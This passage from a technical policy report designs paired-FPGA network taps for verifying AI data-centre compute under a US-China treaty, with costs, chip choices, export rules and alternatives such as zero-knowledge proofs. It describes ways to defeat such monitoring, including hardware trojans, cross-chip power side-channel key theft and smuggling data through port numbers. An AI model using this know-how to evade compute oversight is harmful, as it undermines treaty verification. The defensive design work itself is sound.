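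If Fudan copied the Kintex-7's configuration circuitry, its chip may have the Starbleed flaw too. CNX Software does not mention anyone testing for it, but the states could easily try the attack. A successful attack would be strong evidence of copying, while a failed one would be weaker evidence against it, because Fudan might have copied the circuitry and fixed the flaw.

Two chips can also share a weakness when neither is a copy of the other. Researchers have recovered bitstream encryption keys from older Xilinx and Altera chips by measuring tiny changes in power use during decryption. One of these attacks required about 30,000 measurements. The two companies had designed their chips separately, but neither had hidden the power signal well enough.

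In 2012, Skorobogatov and Woods reported that the ProASIC3, an American flash FPGA, had an undocumented key that gave access to protected functions and could be used to read or change the chip's configuration. They called it a deliberate back door. The manufacturer, Microsemi, denied that it had built in a way to bypass the user's security. It said the researchers had found a factory test facility that was disabled in all chips it shipped, and that nobody could use it on a programmed chip without the customer's passcode.

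Chip makers need test functions to find defective parts, so both chips in a paired module will probably have some. The states should ask each vendor to document them, then leave the test connections off the circuit board wherever possible. But some test functions may use the same connections as normal configuration, and those connections have to stay. Skorobogatov and Woods tested only one American chip family, so their finding does not show whether another vendor's chips share the ProASIC3's weakness.

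### The shared circuit board

In June 2007, computers on the Russian side of the International Space Station shut down together, although engineers had installed them in groups of three so that one failure would not stop the system. Investigators traced the shutdown to moisture in a power-monitoring unit, which had short-circuited a line that could switch off all three computers in a group.

If the two chips share a power supply, one fault could make both fail. This would normally interrupt the evidence without falsifying it, because random errors on the two chips would almost never match. The bigger risk is that an attacker could cut the power, then send traffic while the chips restart. The gateway should hold all traffic until both chips are ready.

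Separate power supplies also help to keep secrets. *Remote Inter-Chip Power Analysis Side-Channel Attacks at Board-Level* (Schellenberg, Gnad and colleagues, 2018) showed that an FPGA configured to sense small voltage changes on a shared supply can steal an encryption key from another chip on the same board, even if the two chips exchange no data.

In a treaty module, a Chinese chip might use this method to steal the American chip's signing key. If the chip could also get the key out of the module, China could put both signatures on a false record and insert it further along the cable, where no comparator would check it. Giving each chip its own filtered power supply would make the signal much weaker but wouldn't remove it completely, because both supplies would still draw from the same building's power.

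Each chip should have its own clock too. The chips don't have to run in step, so a shared clock would save a few dollars at most. With separate clocks, nobody can stop or speed up both chips by tampering with one part.

Of everything the two chips share on the board, the input link is the most dangerous, because neither chip can detect missing traffic. The gateway that inserts the marker frames could remove some traffic before the splitter and send it out by another route. A second splitter on the outgoing fibre, just before it leaves the building, would let the states check that the traffic matched what the module had hashed. It would not reveal a cable that also bypassed the second splitter, so inspectors would still have to trace the fibres.

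The chips also share an enclosure. A blocked fan could overheat them together, and anyone who got inside could reach both. Temperature sensors and nested enclosures reduce these risks, but the chips cannot be physically independent in the same box. The states could put them in separate boxes, each with its own seals, but this would leave more fibre to inspect.

The table lists the shared causes at each layer.

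| Layer | Shared cause | Remedy | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source design | A bug or planted flaw appears in both bitstreams | Joint review, formal proof, or separate designs for frame handling | Mistakes in the requirements, or the same mistake by both teams |
| Toolchain | Malware or shared software alters both bitstreams | Each state repeats the build and checks equivalence with its own tools | Large designs are hard to check, and each chip's format needs a reliable reading tool |
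| Manufacturing | One factory, packaging house or design-software company handles both chips | Disclosure of suppliers, separate factories and sample teardowns | Undisclosed suppliers and changes too small to find |
| Licensed circuits | Both vendors build in the same flawed block | Chips without processors, and different transceiver designs | Transceivers and memory whose origin is hard to establish |
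| Compatible chips | The Chinese chip copies the American one | Bitstream tests and comparison of the circuits under a microscope | Small copied sections |
| Configuration security | An intruder loads matching trojans | Live checks of the bitstream, no exposed test connections, and enclosures | Flaws that nobody has published |
| Power and clock | One fault stops both chips, or one chip reads the other's key | Separate clocks and filtered power supplies | The building's power and weak electrical signals |
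| Input link | Both chips hash incomplete traffic | A second splitter near the exit, and inspection of the fibres | A hidden route out of the building |
| Memory | An altered buffer gives both chips the same false data | Separate memory for each chip | A flaw common to both memory chips |
| Enclosure | Heat or an intruder reaches both chips | Temperature sensors, nested enclosures or separate boxes | An intruder who can defeat both states' seals |

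## Choosing the two chips and paying for the second

A good pair would share few of these weaknesses, but both chips must also keep up with the network link. The Chinese chip is more likely to be too slow, and that would slow the whole module because no hash can leave until both chips have computed it.

### Candidate chips

Cankaya bases the cost estimates for network taps on AMD's Kintex UltraScale+ KU15P, a mid-range American FPGA that costs about $4,000 in volume. The chip could read the headers and compute the hashes for a 400-gigabit link with less than a quarter of its logic. Altera and Lattice chips are also worth considering if their transceivers are fast enough. Microchip's IGLOO2 chips keep their configuration in flash memory, so pairing one with a Chinese SRAM chip would give the module the mix of technologies that NuScale uses in its reactor.

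The GW5AT-138 is the easiest Chinese candidate to assess because its maker, GOWIN Semiconductor (2022), published the chip's main figures at launch. The table compares it with the two American options. A lane is one serial connection into the chip.

| | AMD KU15P | Microchip IGLOO2, largest model | GOWIN GW5AT-138 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 522,720 look-up tables | 150,000 logic elements | 138,000 look-up tables |
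| Transceivers | Lanes faster than 25 gigabits per second | 16 lanes; each group of four can carry 10-gigabit Ethernet | Lanes of up to 12.5 gigabits per second |
| External memory, per pin | Up to 2,666 megabits per second | 667 megabits per second | Up to 1,333 megabits per second |
| Manufacturing process | 16 nanometres | 65 nanometres | 22 nanometres |
| Configuration | SRAM | Flash | SRAM |

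Fudan has much larger chips. Shanghai Fudan Microelectronics' *2025 Annual Report* describes a range of 50,000 to 4 million logic cells, with very large FPGAs coming to market on a process of between 10 and 19 nanometres. These chips would have enough logic, so the states should first ask Fudan about lane speed, then about how much of the design came from American chips. Fudan's largest products also use 2.5D packaging, which puts several pieces of silicon side by side in one case, so inspectors would have to examine every piece.

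Pango sells some chips as substitutes for American ones, and its *Cross Reference Table* describes the Titan-2 series as pin-compatible with Xilinx parts. Pango's PGT180 was not designed to match any foreign chip, which makes it more attractive for a treaty. But the table compares a later version of the PGT180 with the Spartan-6 and Cyclone IV, two old low-cost American families, so the PGT180 would probably be too slow for a 100-gigabit link.

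Anlogic's most advanced chip is still at the planning stage. The company wants to spend about 735 million yuan over three years on at least two series of very large FPGAs, according to its auditor's reply to questions from the Shanghai Stock Exchange (立信会计师事务所, *关于上海安路信息科技股份有限公司申请向特定对象发行股票申请文件的审核问询函的回复*, 2026). The company had spent nothing on the project by January 2026.

The auditor's figures also raise a question about whether Anlogic can keep supplying chips. Its revenue fell from 701 million yuan in 2023 to 520 million in 2025, and it spent the equivalent of two-thirds of its 2025 revenue on research. Sales recovered strongly in early 2026, but the company has been losing money for years. Its weak finances strengthen the case for buying a long-term stock of chips at the start.

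A chip from a third country could help settle disagreements between the first two. NanoXplore in France and Cologne Chip in Germany both make FPGAs. Speed would hardly matter, because the third chip would only have to hash a block again after a mismatch. Hashing a 30,000-byte block in one second requires a throughput of 240 kilobits per second, so even a small chip would do, and one could serve many modules.

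A neutral FPGA is harder to find than a fast one. Cankaya mentions a German network card, the Infodas SDoT, as a precedent for secure FPGA hardware. The card's maker configures the FPGA in a secure facility after fabrication, and the card is approved for information up to NATO SECRET. That approval would reassure Washington but not Beijing, which might object to any European chip because of Europe's ties to NATO.

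### How the slower chip sets the speed

The GW5AT-138 has enough logic to hash 100 gigabits per second, even on cautious assumptions. Cankaya's figures give about 5,500 look-up tables for one SHA3-256 circuit running at 34 gigabits per second on an American chip. If the same circuit took twice as many tables and ran at half the speed on the GOWIN chip, the six circuits needed would use 66,000 tables, a little under half the chip.

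The usual 100-gigabit link sends data over four lanes at about 25 gigabits per second each, twice as fast as a GOWIN lane can receive it. Spreading the traffic over eight lanes, the number the chip's PCIe connection uses, would give 100 gigabits per second at 12.5 per lane, but 100-gigabit Ethernet needs 103 once its encoding is included.

A converter in front of the Chinese chip could turn the fast lanes into slow ones. This would be dangerous, because whoever made the converter could change what the Chinese chip receives. An American-made converter could feed the Chinese chip false traffic to match a forgery by the American chip.

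It would be safer to send the traffic itself through the tapping point as ten 10-gigabit links. A passive splitter on each fibre would send the same light to both vendors' chips. One GOWIN chip with eight lanes could take eight of the ten fibres.

Memory lowers the limit further. To retry after a mismatch, each chip has to store the last tenth of a second of traffic. The GOWIN chip's 64-bit memory connection carries at most 85 gigabits per second, reads and writes combined. Storing traffic at 80 gigabits per second would leave almost no bandwidth for reading it back. A more realistic load is 50 gigabits per second, or five fibres, so a 100-gigabit tap needs two GOWIN chips.

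The KU15P could handle the same tap alone with most of its logic to spare, but that capacity is useless unless the Chinese side can match it. If the Chinese side received 100 gigabits per second but hashed only 80, even a 4-gigabyte buffer would overflow in 1.6 seconds.

A pair of IGLOO2 and GOWIN chips would be slower still. An IGLOO2's sixteen lanes can carry four 10-gigabit links, so the American side would need at least three chips for 100 gigabits per second. Each chip's memory could barely keep up with four links, so a cautious designer might use four chips.

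### From one link to 100,000 AI chips

Cankaya estimates that 400 gigabits per second would be enough for a data centre running a chatbot on 100,000 of Nvidia's Hopper AI chips. The estimate assumes that the chips together produce 200 million tokens per second and send each token in its own packet. At about 250 bytes per packet, that makes 50 gigabytes, or 400 gigabits, per second.

Scaling the earlier figure of 0.77 gigabits per second for 256 chips up to 100,000 chips gives about 300 gigabits per second. The two estimates differ mainly because one assumes 2,000 tokens a second from each chip and the other about 1,500. Cankaya based the lower figure on throughput that the Chinese company DeepSeek reported for its own servers.

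| Pair | Chips for 100 gigabits per second | Chips for 400 gigabits per second | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD KU15P and GOWIN GW5AT-138 | 1 American, 2 Chinese | 1 American, 8 Chinese | Forty slow fibres in place of one fast link |
| Microchip IGLOO2 and GOWIN GW5AT-138 | At least 3 American, 2 Chinese | At least 10 American, 8 Chinese | Both sides are slow |
| AMD KU15P and a large Fudan chip | 1 of each | 1 of each | Needs 16 Fudan lanes at 25 gigabits per second, and proof that the design is independent |

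In the 400-gigabit case, the KU15P would need three separate connections to its memory to store recent traffic.

Actual traffic could be much higher than 400 gigabits per second, because the estimate leaves out backups, software updates and model files. Cankaya therefore also priced a system for 100 times the expected chatbot traffic. For a data centre with 200,000 chips, that is 60 terabits per second, or 150 taps of 400 gigabits per second each.

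The AMD and GOWIN pair is the most practical to prototype. A Fudan chip could reduce the Chinese side from eight chips to one, but only if the company can answer the questions about lanes and origin. The pair with IGLOO2 has the best mix of technologies. It would suit a slower link, such as a 10-gigabit management connection, where one chip from each side is enough.

### What each module costs

The table estimates how much a second vendor adds to the cost of one 400-gigabit tap with an AMD chip. All the prices are assumptions, and most are deliberately high.

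| Addition | Assumed cost |
|---|---|
| Eight GOWIN chips at $1,000 each | $8,000 |
| Memory for 5 gigabytes of recent traffic | $500 |
| Transmitters and receivers for forty 10-gigabit fibres | $8,000 |
| Splitters, comparators and switches | $1,000 |
| Larger circuit board, separate power supply and second enclosure | $5,000 |
| Second set of tests on the finished module | $5,000 |
| **Total** | **$27,500** |

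Adding a standby module on the same link doubles the cost to $55,000, and keeping one spare for every ten modules brings it to about $60,000. For comparison, Cankaya puts the optical and processing parts of an ordinary tap at under $10,000 a unit. Stock exchanges already use similar FPGA taps to record trades.

Prices for the Chinese chip could vary widely. According to the auditor 立信会计师事务所, Fudan's gross margin on FPGAs and related products was about 75% in 2025, while Anlogic's was about 40%. At those margins, a chip that cost 1,000 yuan to make would sell for about 4,000 yuan at Fudan and 1,700 at Anlogic. The auditor attributes the gap to Fudan's focus on high-reliability uses. A treaty body would probably want chips of that grade, so it should expect to pay more. Even if each of the eight chips cost $5,000, the total would rise by only $32,000 a module.

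Electricity adds very little to the cost. If each Chinese chip used 10 watts, the eight in the working module and the eight in the standby would together use about 1,400 kilowatt-hours a year, which would cost about $140 at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

Holding each block at the gateway until its hashes matched would also add little delay, about 40 microseconds for a block of 150 small frames. The block would take 24 microseconds to arrive on a 10-gigabit fibre and another 14 to hash at half the American chip's speed, and comparing the hashes would take about 2. A chatbot typically takes 10 to 100 milliseconds to produce a token, so this adds at most 0.4%. Blocks of large frames would wait about 0.3 milliseconds, which matters more for a fast service but is still short compared with the time data takes to cross the internet.

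### What an outage costs

Lost service could easily cost more than the equipment. Cankaya gives an example in which 256 AI chips produce 50 billion tokens a day, which sell for $2 per million, or $100,000 a day in total. At that rate, 100,000 chips would generate about $39 million in revenue a day, or $450 a second.

Radiation would contribute almost nothing to this. At the illustrative upset rate used earlier, the nine chips in an AMD and GOWIN module would cause a false alarm about once in 130 years, and a retry lasting a tenth of a second would cost $45. But an hour-long outage, perhaps from a failed power supply, would cost about $1.6 million. Preventing one minute of downtime would cover the second vendor's share of the cost of a standby module.

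These figures assume the data centre sells everything it can produce. Even at a tenth of that revenue, preventing ten minutes of downtime would justify the standby.

### Engineering that the states pay for once

The second port needs its own wrapper, tests and proofs, and the states may have to build a tool that reads the Chinese bitstream. They would also have to test the chips in a neutron beam and tear some of them down. Suppose 20 American and 20 Chinese engineers worked on this for two years. Anlogic budgets 650,000 yuan a year for a chip designer, so the Chinese team would cost 26 million yuan, or about $3.7 million at 7 yuan to the dollar. The American team would cost $12 million, assuming $300,000 a year for each engineer. With another $10 million for laboratories and equipment, the total would be about $26 million.

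For a pilot at one site, the engineering would therefore cost hundreds of times as much as the module. That cost becomes reasonable once many sites share it. Cankaya cites an Epoch AI projection that the world will have AI chips equivalent to about 100 million H100s (a Hopper model) by 2027. At 400 gigabits per 100,000 chips, a thousand taps would cover their chatbot traffic, and the engineering cost would come to $26,000 per tap.

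The states would have to repeat some of this work if a vendor stopped making the chip or changed its toolchain. They would pay far more if no existing Chinese chip proved suitable. Anlogic's budget of 735 million yuan, about $105 million, is a useful guide to the cost of developing new FPGAs. It includes 326 million yuan for wages, 254 million for trial manufacturing and testing, and 54 million for licensed circuits for high-speed connections. Even a new Chinese FPGA may therefore contain a transceiver designed by another company.

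### Comparing the cost with the data centre

Cankaya cites an Epoch AI estimate that xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, with 200,000 AI chips, cost about $9.3 billion. A site half that size would cost $4.65 billion.

| What the site pays for | Extra cost of the second vendor | Share of the site's cost |
|---|---|---|
| One 400-gigabit tap with standby and spares, for 100,000 AI chips | $60,000 | 0.001% |
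| The same tap and all the one-off engineering | $26 million | 0.6% |
| 150 such taps, for 200,000 AI chips and 100 times the expected traffic | $9 million | 0.1% |

All three are below 1%, the strictest target anyone has proposed. In the system overview, Cankaya asks for verification to cost less than 10% of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1%. The note on taps lowers the upper figure to 5%. These targets are judgments about what governments and companies would accept, and no survey or negotiation has tested them. Aarne and Petrie's statement that a rise from 5% to 10% "would not be fatal" is also a judgment, and their percentages are examples, not figures from a costed design.

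Some of the figures behind the table are more reliable than others. The hashing speed comes from a circuit on a real FPGA, and the chips' sizes come from their makers. The traffic and the data centre's cost are estimates. The prices in the module's budget are the least reliable, but the true prices would have to be several hundred times higher for a single tap to reach 1%.

Aarne and Petrie's percentages are higher because they are for a security processor that would accompany every AI chip, so its cost grows with the number of chips. If an AI chip cost $30,000, a 5% increase would add $1,500 per chip, or $150 million for 100,000 chips. Adding a second vendor to the tap costs about 60 cents per AI chip, because all 100,000 share one link to the outside.

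The cheaper device, a tap at the edge of the building, also observes less. It records what enters and leaves, while a processor beside each AI chip could monitor work that stays inside.

Taps inside the data centre fall between these cases. Cankaya estimates that a group of 256 AI chips, costing about $12 million, would need to hash 3 terabits per second of storage traffic. Three to six American FPGAs and their optical parts would cost $35,000 to $60,000, or 0.3 to 0.5% of the group's cost. Matching that speed would take 60 GOWIN chips, which at $1,000 each would raise the total to 0.8 to 1% of the group's cost. The optical parts for 300 slow fibres would push it above 1%.

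Supply would then be a bigger problem than money. Equipping the projected 100 million H100-equivalents this way would take about 23 million GOWIN chips. Cankaya guesses from revenue figures that the whole industry makes only a few million mid-range and high-end FPGAs a year. Paired modules at the edge could use today's Chinese chips, but those on the storage network would need much faster ones.

### Export and procurement rules

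An American company may need a licence to send its half of the pair to China. The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which the United States and other exporting countries coordinate their controls, covers any FPGA whose transceivers can together send 500 gigabits per second or more in one direction. Sixteen lanes at 32 gigabits per second exceed that threshold, and the KU15P has more than that. For a 100-gigabit tap, the states could choose a smaller American chip below the threshold, although a licence might still depend on who was buying the chip and why.

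Fudan is on the US Entity List, which restricts what companies can supply to it but does not by itself stop Americans from buying its chips. But engineers building a treaty module have to work with Fudan, and they might need to send it test equipment or unpublished details of a fault, either of which could require a licence. Publishing the source design would help, because American export rules generally don't cover published technology.

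US government buyers face another restriction. From December 2027, Section 5949 of the defence authorisation act passed in December 2022 bars federal agencies from buying electronics that contain chips from certain Chinese manufacturers, including the foundry SMIC. A Chinese FPGA made by SMIC would follow the security advice to use separate factories, because it would not share a Taiwanese foundry with the American chip, but a federal agency would need a waiver to buy the module.

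China's Government Procurement Law requires public bodies to buy domestic goods, with exceptions such as goods unavailable in China. A paired module needs an American chip by design, so officials might accept that the exception applies. It would be safer to state in the treaty that it does, because a state-owned data centre could otherwise use the procurement rules as a reason to delay installation.

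The treaty would therefore need an exemption in both countries' laws for named chip models, in agreed numbers, for use only in treaty modules. The exemption should also cover:

- the vendors' toolchains, licences and updates
- technical documents and fault reports, including conversations between the two countries' engineers
- spare chips, and the return of suspect ones to a laboratory in either country
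- purchase and installation by government agencies, state-owned companies and private operators

The supply arrangement should also survive new sanctions. A government that could cut off the other's vendor halfway through the treaty could stop repairs without formally withdrawing. The states could require several months' notice before any restriction took effect on treaty parts, and keep enough chips and installed copies of both toolchains under joint custody to maintain the modules during the notice period.

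## Other ways to avoid trusting a rival's chip

A paired module needs two supply chains, two toolchains and exemptions under both countries' laws, so the states should check whether another method would work with less trouble. They could use a separate box for each state, supervise the production of one joint chip, open a random sample of the chips they buy, use processors simple enough to understand completely, or replace some of the hardware with mathematical proofs. For each method, they need to know what they would have to trust, whether the Prover's secrets would stay safe, how complicated the equipment would be and how soon engineers could build it.

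### A separate box for each state

The Secure Gateway Device, a design by Cankaya and colleagues, hashes the same traffic as a paired module but lets each state use its own equipment. It stands between the network inside the data centre and the equipment at the edge that encrypts and decrypts traffic. Outgoing traffic passes through it in four steps:

1. A header rewriter replaces the header fields that a sender can choose with random numbers from a coin flip between the two states. It then sends the packets on a fixed schedule.
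2. An optical splitter gives the Verifier's processor a copy of the traffic, and the processor hashes the contents.
3. The Prover's processor hashes its own copy and checks that the Verifier's processor is sending out the same hashes and nothing else.
4. The hashes pass through the Prover's re-timer, and the Verifier's processor checks that the re-timer has not changed them.

The header rewriter is the most complicated part. Without it, a customer's computer could choose port number 5000 to send a 0 and 5001 to send a 1. At 1,000 requests a second, it could smuggle about 10 megabytes a day into the data centre this way. The rewriter swaps the port number for a random one and keeps the original in a table, so the reply still reaches the right program. A paired module would need the same rewriter, because it hashes only the contents of each frame.

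Neither state has to trust the rewriter, since both know the random numbers and can watch its output. Each state trusts its own processor, the optical parts, and the guards who make sure no other cable leaves the building. Protecting secrecy is about as hard as in a paired module, because the Verifier's processor also receives all the traffic unencrypted.

Cankaya and colleagues reached 39 megabits per second in a Python simulation, about 2,600 times too slow for a 100-gigabit link. Nobody has yet tested the complete gateway in hardware. The researchers also want security specialists to attack the design.

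*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes a similar device called a verifier interlock. The interlock commits to encrypted traffic, and the Verifier later picks an output at random and asks the Prover to show that a permitted computation would have predicted it. The better the prediction, the less room the output has for hidden data. This design has not been built either, and the paper only sketches a plan for a prototype.

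### The audit room

The hashes establish what the traffic was, but somebody still has to check whether it broke the rules. In the system overview, Cankaya proposes doing this in an isolated room inside the Prover's data centre. The room would hold at least three small computer clusters with different hardware, software and supply chains. The Prover would trust one, the Verifier another and a third party the third. All the equipment might fit in three server racks.

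The Verifier uses a one-way link to send in the hashes it wants to check. The Prover supplies the matching data, along with details such as the model's weights, the software versions and how many requests the AI chips were handling at once. Each cluster checks the data against the hashes, repeats the AI computation and looks for forbidden uses. The room releases a verdict only if all the clusters agree. If the data are missing or do not match their hash, the Prover fails the check. If the repeated computation gives a different output, or the clusters disagree, the states have to investigate.

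Repeating a large model's work takes powerful AI chips, which are far too complicated for either state to check. Cankaya therefore gives each party a small trusted computer that directs fast, untrusted chips. The small computer sends these chips the inputs but not the output the Prover claimed, then compares their output with the claimed one itself. This prevents a sabotaged chip from copying the claimed output. However, the Prover might hide the output in the inputs, so this protection would need testing against a Prover who writes its own requests.

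The audit room needs stricter secrecy than the gateway because the Verifier's computers inside it handle model weights and customers' data. Cankaya warns that leaking even a few bits could matter. The overview leaves open how to install the clusters, how to power them safely, and whether every data centre needs its own room.

A paired module could not do this work because it only hashes traffic. But the room needs hashes from a trustworthy source, and a paired module could supply them as well as a gateway could.

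### When one module is better than two boxes

A joint module may seem unnecessary if each state can install its own box. Separate boxes do not share a circuit board, a power supply or an enclosure. Neither state has to read the other's bitstreams or approve its choice of chip. A state with slow FPGAs can use more of them, or a different kind of processor. Separate boxes look like the better choice at the edge of a large data centre, where a few links carry all the traffic and guards are already present.

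A joint module makes more sense where there are many links and little space. Cankaya suggests that taps could surround groups of a few hundred AI chips to show which hardware handled each request. A data centre with 100,000 AI chips has about 390 groups of 256. Using two separate boxes per group would require about 780 devices, each with its own seals and power supply, spread through the server halls. Paired modules would halve that number, and technicians could replace each one as a single sealed unit.

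Today's Chinese FPGAs are fast enough for this job. A group of 256 AI chips serving a chatbot sends out about 0.77 gigabits per second, so a 10-gigabit link would be enough, and one IGLOO2 and one GOWIN chip could handle that link. The group would also have to load its models over the link, which would take about 13 minutes for a one-terabyte model. Even at an assumed $20,000 each, the modules would add less than 0.2% to the cost of the AI chips.

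The module's advantage over two separate boxes is its size. It would not give better evidence, because the boxes could also sign the same hash and send both signatures to the Verifier or to other countries.

### One chip that both states supervise

A joint chip would replace the pair with a single part that both states trust. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes how experts from each side could review the design documents and source code and question every decision. Aarne and Petrie suggest building on open-source security projects such as OpenTitan and Caliptra, whose limited funding governments could easily increase.

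The states would also have to make sure that the factory produced the chip they had approved. Aarne and Petrie propose several safeguards:

- The factory's machines could be locked to the approved design until an international representative authorised a change.
- Observers from each bloc would stay on site, with cameras and background checks on staff.
- Finished chips would go to randomly chosen laboratories for testing by someone other than the manufacturer.
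- Customers would receive a random mix of chips, so an attacker could not direct a bad batch to one data centre.

An attacker would have to defeat most of these at once. Aarne and Petrie think even an imperfect version would probably make production harder to attack than other parts of the system, but nobody has tried it on a chip meant for two rival states.

Ilhan and colleagues also favour several layers of checks, with the strictest for the chips whose sabotage would do the most harm. They suggest neutral verification authorities and ways for manufacturers to share evidence without revealing trade secrets. Cankaya is much more pessimistic, partly because of the record in nuclear arms control, and recommends that researchers give very low priority to processors trusted by both states.

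If a joint chip worked, it would protect secrets better than a pair, because only one chip would see the traffic. But a trojan that escaped every check could deceive both states.

A joint chip would also take longer. The Hardware AI Governance Lab at Oxford expects to publish its first design profile for governance hardware in late 2026 and to support working demonstrations after that. A supervised production line would be hard to justify for a few thousand network taps, but it makes more sense for the security processors that Aarne and Petrie want beside every AI chip, because the states could spread the cost over millions of parts.

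### Opening a random sample of chips

The states could instead buy ordinary chips, open a random sample and compare them with the approved design. Existing laboratories can do this, and it puts no traffic at risk. *Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming*, a set of notes from a crypto workshop, considers how to do such checks without relying on the manufacturer's honesty.

The manufacturer must not know in advance which chips the inspectors will open, or it could tamper only with the others. Both states should therefore record every serial number and seal the batch before they draw the sample by coin flip.

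Aarne and Petrie suggest examining one finished device in a thousand. If an attacker had compromised 1,000 devices, the sample would have a 63% chance of including at least one of them. The chance falls to 10% with 100 compromised devices and to 0.1% with only one. Sampling is therefore much better at finding mass sabotage than at finding a few compromised chips meant for one important site.

The number of chips the inspectors open matters more than the size of the batch. The table uses the sampling formula for the Prover's records and assumes the inspectors find nothing wrong. The last column uses Cankaya's price of $4,000 for the American KU15P.

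| Chips opened | Share of bad chips ruled out, with 95% confidence | Most bad chips likely in 10,000 modules | Cost of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Above 2.95% | 295 | $400,000 |
| 300 | Above 0.99% | 99 | $1.2 million |
| 1,000 | Above 0.30% | 30 | $4 million |
| 3,000 | Above 0.10% | 10 | $12 million |

These figures assume that inspectors recognise every bad chip they open. If they recognised only one in ten, they would have to open ten times as many for the same confidence. They could miss nearly all Trojans that change only the chemical doping of the transistors.

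Inspectors can deter cheating without finding every bad chip. Cankaya cites a result from cryptography that cheating is not worthwhile once the chance of detection, multiplied by the loss from being caught, exceeds the expected gain. A vendor that sells chips worldwide has a lot to lose from one confirmed trojan.

Sampling works particularly well with a pair. Suppose China has put a trojan in 1% of the American chips, and the states have distributed the chips at random. China can forge evidence only in modules with a trojan, but it doesn't know which those are. If it tries in a module without one, the two chips' outputs will differ. In a module with only an American chip, a failed attempt might go unnoticed, because the chip would hash the trigger as ordinary traffic. A trojan could reveal its location to China through radio emissions or power use, so the module would still need its shielding.

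### Simple and old processors

A processor that both states fully understand would solve the trust problem directly. Besides the Apple IIe, Cankaya cites two other warhead-inspection systems that rely on simplicity. CIVET runs jointly developed software on simple hardware and shows inspectors only a yes or no. TRIS uses custom hardware for one operation on a compressed radiation spectrum. Both process much less data than a network tap would have to.

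To hash 136 bytes with SHA3-256, a processor has to update 200 bytes of internal state 24 times. An Apple IIe takes about nine clock cycles to read and rewrite a byte, so these updates alone would take it 43,000 cycles, or 43 milliseconds. It could hash at most about 25 kilobits per second, so keeping up with a 100-gigabit link would require four million Apple IIes.

A modern chip that only hashed would be much faster and still fairly simple, but its manufacturer, unlike the maker of a blank FPGA, would know what to sabotage. The tap would also need a fast optical receiver. Cankaya points out that such a receiver needs a sophisticated signal processor to turn light into bits, so the tap would not be simple even if the hashing circuit were.

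Old processors could still help a paired module with jobs that don't need speed. If the two FPGAs' outputs didn't match, an Apple IIe could rehash the disputed 30,000-byte block. This would take more than ten seconds, and probably a few minutes with real software. Both states could then see which FPGA was wrong without relying on a modern computer.

### Proofs in place of trusted computers

A zero-knowledge proof lets the Prover show that a statement is true without revealing the secret data behind it. In a treaty, the statement might be that the Prover has data matching a given hash, and that running the approved model on those data gives a given output. The Verifier checks the proof on its own computer at home. Neither state has to trust the other's hardware, and no foreign device needs access to the data during the audit.

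Producing such proofs takes a lot of computing power and memory. Cankaya reports that the ZKML system needs about an hour on 128 processor cores and a terabyte of memory for a model with 81 million parameters. zkLLM, a 2024 system for language models, took 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. The same chip can run that pass in under a second, so the proof takes about a thousand times as long or more.

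Random sampling makes this amount of computation more manageable. One A100 could produce about 108 proofs a day. Cankaya calculates that 100 such chips, or 0.05% of a data centre with 200,000, could prove about 11,000 requests a day. If every proof succeeded, the Verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the day's requests had broken the rules. For a model 100 times larger, the same confidence would take 1,000 chips, provided the computation per proof keeps growing as slowly as it did in zkLLM's tests. Nobody has confirmed that growth rate for such a large model, although newer proof systems may need less computation.

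Another obstacle is that the proofs work with whole numbers, while AI chips use floating-point numbers, so the outputs may differ slightly unless the proof also reproduces the original rounding. Cankaya considers that an open problem. The usual systems also require the Prover to publish the model's architecture, which companies may regard as secret.

zkLLM's time covers only the model. A treaty proof would also have to show that the secret data match the module's hash. For a 30,000-byte block, that means proving about 221 runs of SHA3-256's scrambling function, with 8.5 million AND operations.

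Even if proofs took little compute, they could not replace the second FPGA. A proof can show that a hash matches some data, but not that the data crossed the network link. If a sabotaged chip hashed an innocent-looking record in place of the real traffic, the Prover could produce a valid proof about the false record. Proofs would replace the audit room, but the states would still need a gateway or a paired module to record the traffic.

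### Combining the methods

| Method | What each state must trust | Prover's secrets | Complexity | Likely timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paired module | Its own chip, the shared design, the board and the enclosure | Both chips see the traffic | Two ports of one design | Perhaps two years |
| Separate boxes | Its own box, the optical parts and the guards | The Verifier's box sees the traffic | More equipment, but less of it shared | Months for a demonstration |
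| Joint chip | The whole design and production process | One chip sees the traffic | Very high | Many years |
| Random inspection | The sampling and the laboratory's ability to find trojans | No added risk | Moderate | Now |
| Simple processor | A circuit that both can understand | Few places to hide a leak | Low | Now, for slow jobs |
| Proofs | The mathematics and its own checking software | No foreign device sees the data | High, mainly in software | Now for small models, uncertain for large ones |

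The states should combine pairing with random inspection from the start, since inspection makes each state's own chip more trustworthy and needs no new technology. They could add an old processor for disputed blocks, and replace the audit room with proofs if the computation these require falls far enough. If a joint chip ever became available, the module could use it as a third chip, recording its hash but not requiring it.

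Separate boxes suit the few fast links at the edge of a large data centre, while paired modules suit the hundreds of slower links inside it. Both use the same hashing rules and header rewriter, so the states could start with boxes at the edge and reuse much of that work in the smaller paired modules.
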